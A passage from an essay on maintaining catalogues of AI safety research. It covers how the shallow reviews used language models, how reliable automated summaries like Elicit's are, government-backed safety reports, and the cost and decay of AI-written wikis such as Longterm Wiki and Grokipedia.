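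5. People went through all the links that had passed the filter, reclassified them and added many more by hand.
6. People wrote the entries, and models helped with the final formatting.

The team gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It had hoped to do less by hand, but the automated pass systematically left out relevant work. The reviewers mentioned "LLM laziness", which regular users of these tools complain about, but knew of no proper study of it.

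The reviewers manually checked only the links that the model had kept, so a relevant paper that the model had rejected would be included only if somebody happened to add it. They reduced this risk by filtering conservatively, and they published the rejected links along with the others.

The process may also explain the invented titles in the AE Studio entry. The links were correct and people wrote the text, but models handled the catalogue details and the formatting, and either step could have introduced false titles. It is harder to see how either step could have produced the critique that didn't exist. Neither the team nor its outside reviewers caught the mistake.

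### How far can a reader trust an automated summary?

Some of the most favourable figures concern Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Sourcely, which sells research software, reports that the German firm VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik used Elicit in early 2025 to expand a literature review from 50 papers to 550, and that Elicit extracted 1,502 of 1,511 data points correctly (99.4 per cent). Sourcely also puts the accuracy of Elicit's summaries at 94 per cent, based on internal evaluations.

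Both numbers come from marketing material, and they measure different things. A data point in a literature review often has one right answer, such as the number of people in a trial. A summary can get every number right and still miss why a paper matters. Even if the 94 per cent figure held for alignment research, about 48 of 800 summaries would be bad, and readers wouldn't know which.

The London School of Economics advises its researchers to use Elicit for exploring a subject but not for a systematic review. One reason is that Elicit can't read work behind a paywall. This matters less in alignment, where much of the work is on arXiv or the forums. LSE's *Literature Review* also warns that as the tools improve, researchers may stop reading the papers and accept the summaries as faithful, which could happen in any field. Shah had worried about researchers relying on his summaries outside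 their own speciality, even though he had read the papers himself.

### Reports with governments behind them

Governments can pay for a summary that no volunteer could produce. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. A yearly report goes out of date quickly, so the team published two shorter updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 25 November 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

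The updates make the report a recurring summary, and its backing makes it depend less on one person's spare time than Shah's newsletter did. But it serves a different purpose from a database, because policymakers need to know how well a type of safeguard works and don't need a separate entry on each paper about it.

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, the second in a series. Participants included people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Singapore wanted to encourage public and private investment in safety research so that the research keeps up with what AI can do. A document meant to win agreement and money from so many institutions is unlikely to record that a particular agenda has failed.

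The official reports also share some people with the volunteer reviews. Stephen Casper is one of Bengio's co-authors, and Tan Zhi Xuan took part in the Singapore exchange. Arb Research thanks both for helping with the 2025 shallow review. If all three documents agree on something, that may be partly because of these shared advisers.

Individuals still do much of the work of telling people about new research. Johannes Gasteiger writes a monthly digest called AI Safety at the Frontier, and the shallow reviewers used his links, along with those of Mowshowitz and two others, to find work for their 2025 review. The digests therefore also help to build the yearly record, and if several of them stopped, the reviewers would lose some of their sources.

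### A wiki for a few dollars a page

Longterm Wiki is the clearest test of whether cheap writing is enough to keep such a record going. Ozzie Gooen built it to cover AI risk and the organisations working on it, and language models wrote all of it, mainly through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He estimated that a basic page cost $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. At those prices, a thousand basic pages would have cost less than the cheapest version of the 2024 shallow review.

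Checking was cheaper still, at about two cents for each page Claude graded, according to Longterm Wiki's technical documentation. One of the wiki's quality standards required at least ten citations and 800 words. Software can easily count citations, but the count doesn't show whether they support the text. Gooen warned readers that any percentage or letter grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess.

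He had expected LongtermWiki to need people to run it, and its planning documents describe a project of two person-years. But according to the wiki, nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026.

Gooen's organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, was also winding down. After about seven years, QURI announced that it would do no new research and develop no new software. It promised to maintain its key software, naming Guesstimate and SquiggleHub but not the wiki. Gooen wrote in a comment that he had wanted to help researchers in effective altruism and related circles, and suspected that QURI would have served them less well if it had focused on making money. That was a reasonable choice, but it left QURI with no income from customers to pay for upkeep.

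The shallow reviews are somewhat exposed to the same problem, because QURI and Gooen built the website for the 2025 edition. If the site disappears, the data should survive in the spreadsheet and the public code repository, though these would be less convenient for readers.

More money doesn't guarantee upkeep either. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, lets readers submit corrections. Lawfare reported that its automated system stopped processing them in late April 2026. Until then it had approved or implemented 76.5 per cent of the factual edits. Factual corrections made up 97 per cent of all submissions, so spam doesn't explain the halt. People kept sending corrections to a queue that no automated system was monitoring.

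A wiki may last longer if its owner uses it every day. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has popularised a design in which a model writes and updates the pages but never changes the original documents, so the owner can always check a page against its sources. The design is attractive because the model does the maintenance that nobody on a team wants to do. A journalist at Platformer built such a wiki from the publication's archive since 2020, and its page on Meta now has more than 12,000 words and 1,300 links. The journalist finds it very useful but says it still needs a fair amount of maintenance. Shah likewise got more from his own spreadsheet than anyone else did, and he kept it up for as long as he wrote the newsletter.

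### Which parts of the work still need people?

The evidence only partly supports having language models collect and sort the research while people judge the results.

Language models sorted papers into existing categories well enough to save the 2025 reviewers time, though people had to check the results. The models were much worse at devising the categories. Leech called the AI version of the taxonomy "extremely lacklustre" and predicted that the team would again have to do much of the rethinking by hand. But his experiments were from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so he thought they were worth testing again.

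A language model can easily rate how much something matters, and Longterm Wiki had an importance rating for every page. Knowing whether such ratings are right is much harder, and people have trouble with this too. In an editorial published alongside the 2025 review, Leech wished he could give a number for how much safer or more dangerous the year had made AI, but admitted he couldn't.

Correcting mistakes can also be partly automated. Grokipedia's system accepted factual edits in bulk while it was running, although some of those edits may have been wrong. Withdrawing an opinion is different, because it helps readers to know whose opinion it was and that the person has reconsidered it. Leech, for example, used to think that character training, which shapes a model's personality, was separate from alignment training and less important, but he wrote in the editorial that he was no longer sure.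 If a model regenerates a page with a new rating, readers may see only a different number.

Models could still help people notice what needs reconsidering. Several criticisms disappeared from the shallow reviews between editions, and the reviewers moved debate into the graveyard and later back out. A model could compare each new edition with the last and list every such change, and the reviewers would then identify which ones they intended.

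They may soon need that kind of help. They estimate that the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year, and at that rate 800 links would become more than 1,600 within four years. They expect that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop making sense, even with language models assisting.
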